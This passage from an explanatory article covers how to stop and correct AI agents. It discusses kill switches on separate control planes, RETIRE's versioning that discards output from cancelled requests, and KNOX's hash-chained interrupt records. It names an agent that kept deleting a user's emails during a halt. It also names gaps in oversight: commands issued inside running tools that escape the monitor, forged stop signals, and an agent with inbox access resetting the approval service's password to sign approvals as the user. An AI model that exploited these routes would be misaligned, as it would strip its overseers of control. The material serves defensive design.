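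Killing the processes worked because it didn't require the agent to read, recognise or obey anything. But Yue could do it only at the computer, and she lost more emails while she ran to it. So an out-of-band halt is of little use if the person who notices the problem can't reach it.

Yue also contributed to the 2026 report in which experts convened by Singapore recommend keeping stops and overrides outside the agent's reasoning loop. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority applied its own framework for agents to OpenClaw and similarly recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane, meaning infrastructure that the agent can't alter. Huawei's rules forbid agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process. None of these recommendations or rules includes measurements of how well such a halt works in practice.

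The same experts want options between leaving an agent alone and shutting it down. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a "containment ladder" that starts by limiting how often the agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch. With an email agent, an operator might first limit deletions to one a minute and then revoke the agent's access to the mailbox. Revoking access would take effect at the email provider, so the user could do it from a phone, and it would also stop any subagent that used the same login. It wouldn't restore deleted emails. For that, Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so an operator can reverse them together.

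### Old work that arrives after the stop

Killing everything is too blunt when the user only wants the agent to switch plans. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that is about to change an API, the interface through which other programs use a piece of software. The user tells it to keep the API and change only the code behind it. The harness cancels the request to the model and sends a new one, but some of the old request's output may already be waiting in a queue.

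Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia tested vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models. In 18 trials, 170 tokens from cancelled requests still arrived after the cancellation. If such tokens completed a command to delete a folder, a harness that didn't check for cancellation could run the command after the user had said stop.

Their system, RETIRE, gives each piece of work two labels. The scope identifies work that the harness replaces together, which may include several requests, and the version says which attempt at that work it belongs to. The process after an interruption is as follows:

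1. The server raises the scope's version from e to e + 1. From then on, it rejects all output and stored results marked e.
2. It stops starting new calculations for the old version and brings those under way to a safe stopping point.
3. It finds the part of the old context that the new plan shares, and checks that the stored keys and values for it are complete and that no old calculation can still change them.
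4. It starts the new version from this shared part.
5. It frees the old version's memory once nothing is using it.

The server checks the version several times, including on delivery, because output may become obsolete while it waits in the queue. Suppose version 4 of the cleaning agent writes "delete subfolder B" and the user interrupts before the command arrives. The interruption changes the current version to 5, so the server discards the command. The version number keeps the agent's old output from being treated as current, just as the counter on a human message keeps old orders from being treated as new.

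RETIRE blocked all obsolete tokens in its tests. When a model was reading a long prompt, the time needed to stop the old work fell from 3.2 seconds to 0.13. In a separate comparison, the new plan's first token arrived a median of 17.1% sooner, partly because the server didn't have to process the shared text again.

Zhang and colleagues then replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded coding-agent interruptions, which contained 24 interruptions in three bursts. They kept the recorded timing but replaced the content with artificial prompts. Ordinary cancellation delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens and left as many as 22 abandoned runs active at once. Only 3 of the 9 final versions, the ones users were waiting for, produced any output. RETIRE delivered no obsolete tokens, and all 9 final versions made progress. When nobody interrupts, its checks slow text generation by about 1%.

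The server can't recall a command it has already delivered. Zhang and colleagues leave it to the harness to handle actions outside the server and to decide whether a message should interrupt the work. If the harness treats "leave the files alone" as a comment to read later, the version number doesn't change and the old plan remains valid.

### Proof that somebody stopped the agent

After an incident, a user or regulator may want proof that a stop took effect and that nobody has removed the record of it from the log. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment for regulators that keeps such a record. It runs the agent in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor and graphics card that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement about which code it started with.

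Before the agent begins, a planning model converts the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls and conditions for stopping, such as a timeout or an external stop signal. A monitor checks each call before it runs. If a stop condition holds, the monitor doesn't run the call and adds an "interrupt" entry to the record. It connects the entries with the formula

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

where H is a hash function, mᵢ is the hash of entry i's content, seqᵢ is the entry's number and cᵢ₋₁ is the result for the previous entry. Each result depends on all the earlier ones. If someone deleted the interrupt entry, or moved it from after a deletion to before it, the final result would change. The hardware's signature covers that final result, so a regulator can repeat the calculation and find the mismatch.

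Duddu and colleagues tested the stop rule on 400 cases, half of which called for a stop, with three models as the agent. The monitor made the right decision every time, as expected, because it applies a fixed rule without using a language model. The rule and its record added 18 to 27 milliseconds to runs of 2.8 to 77 seconds, always less than 1%. The tools in the test returned placeholder responses, so the result doesn't show what happens when a stop arrives halfway through a real deletion.

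In a related test by Duddu and colleagues, the monitor blocked every forbidden operation that the agent requested through it, but only 48% of those that began inside a tool already running. They had to add restrictions in the operating system to block the rest. A stop that only refuses the next tool call has the same gap, because a cleaning script that the agent has already started can keep deleting files.

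The stop rule checks whether an external stop signal is present, not who sent it, so a forged stop would produce as valid a record as a real one. If several subagents are working, only the affected one stops and the others finish their tasks. Ending the whole process, as Yue did, is the most reliable way to stop the agent, but it leaves the weakest record because KNOX loses everything in memory, including any unfinished proofs. The design also assumes that nobody with physical access attacks the machine and that the chip makers' signatures are trustworthy.

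### What marks leave unsolved

A harness can verify that the user sent "Leave these files and delete the copies instead", but it can't work out which files are the copies. A fixed rule can carry out a stop because a stop means the same thing in every task, but the model has to interpret a correction. The harness can still pause the agent whenever an authenticated message arrives and let it continue only after the model has read the message. Yue's agent would then have stopped deleting before it interpreted her message. The drawback is that every remark would pause the agent, including "looks good so far", and the model may still choose the wrong files afterwards.

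Quotation causes trouble even when the mark is accurate. Suppose the user writes, "Why does your plan say 'Stop, leave the files alone'?" The message has a valid code and the user's label, but the user isn't giving an order. An interface could keep track of pasted text and mark the quoted words as the model's output, since source embeddings apply to individual tokens. But users also paste the agent's text to endorse it, as in "Do this now:" followed by six lines from the agent's plan. If those lines keep the model's label, the agent might not treat them as an order. If they get the user's label, a line the user never read gains the user's authority, even though the code proves only that the user sent the message.

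When a main agent relays a stop to a subagent in its own words, such as "The user wants us to stop", the message has no valid code. The main agent could forward the original message, but the subagent would reject that too if it checked for its own run identifier. The two harnesses would need a shared scope that covers the whole job, like the one in RETIRE that groups several requests under one version number. Until they have one, a subagent can safely pause on a relayed stop and ask. For a relayed approval, it should require the original message with its code and the list of files that the user approved, because a main agent that has mistaken its own "yes" for the user's will sincerely report that the user approved.

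The most basic problem is that an agent may be able to write to the place that signals come from. If it controls the screen where the user types, it can enter an approval itself, and the phone or computer will sign it correctly. An agent that runs under the user's own account may be able to read the signing key from a file. Developers can move the key to a separate device, but many services let people reset a password by email. If the service that issues stops and approvals does this, an agent with access to the user's inbox could request a reset, read the message and sign in as the user. Account recovery for that service therefore has to avoid every mailbox and device that the agent can open.
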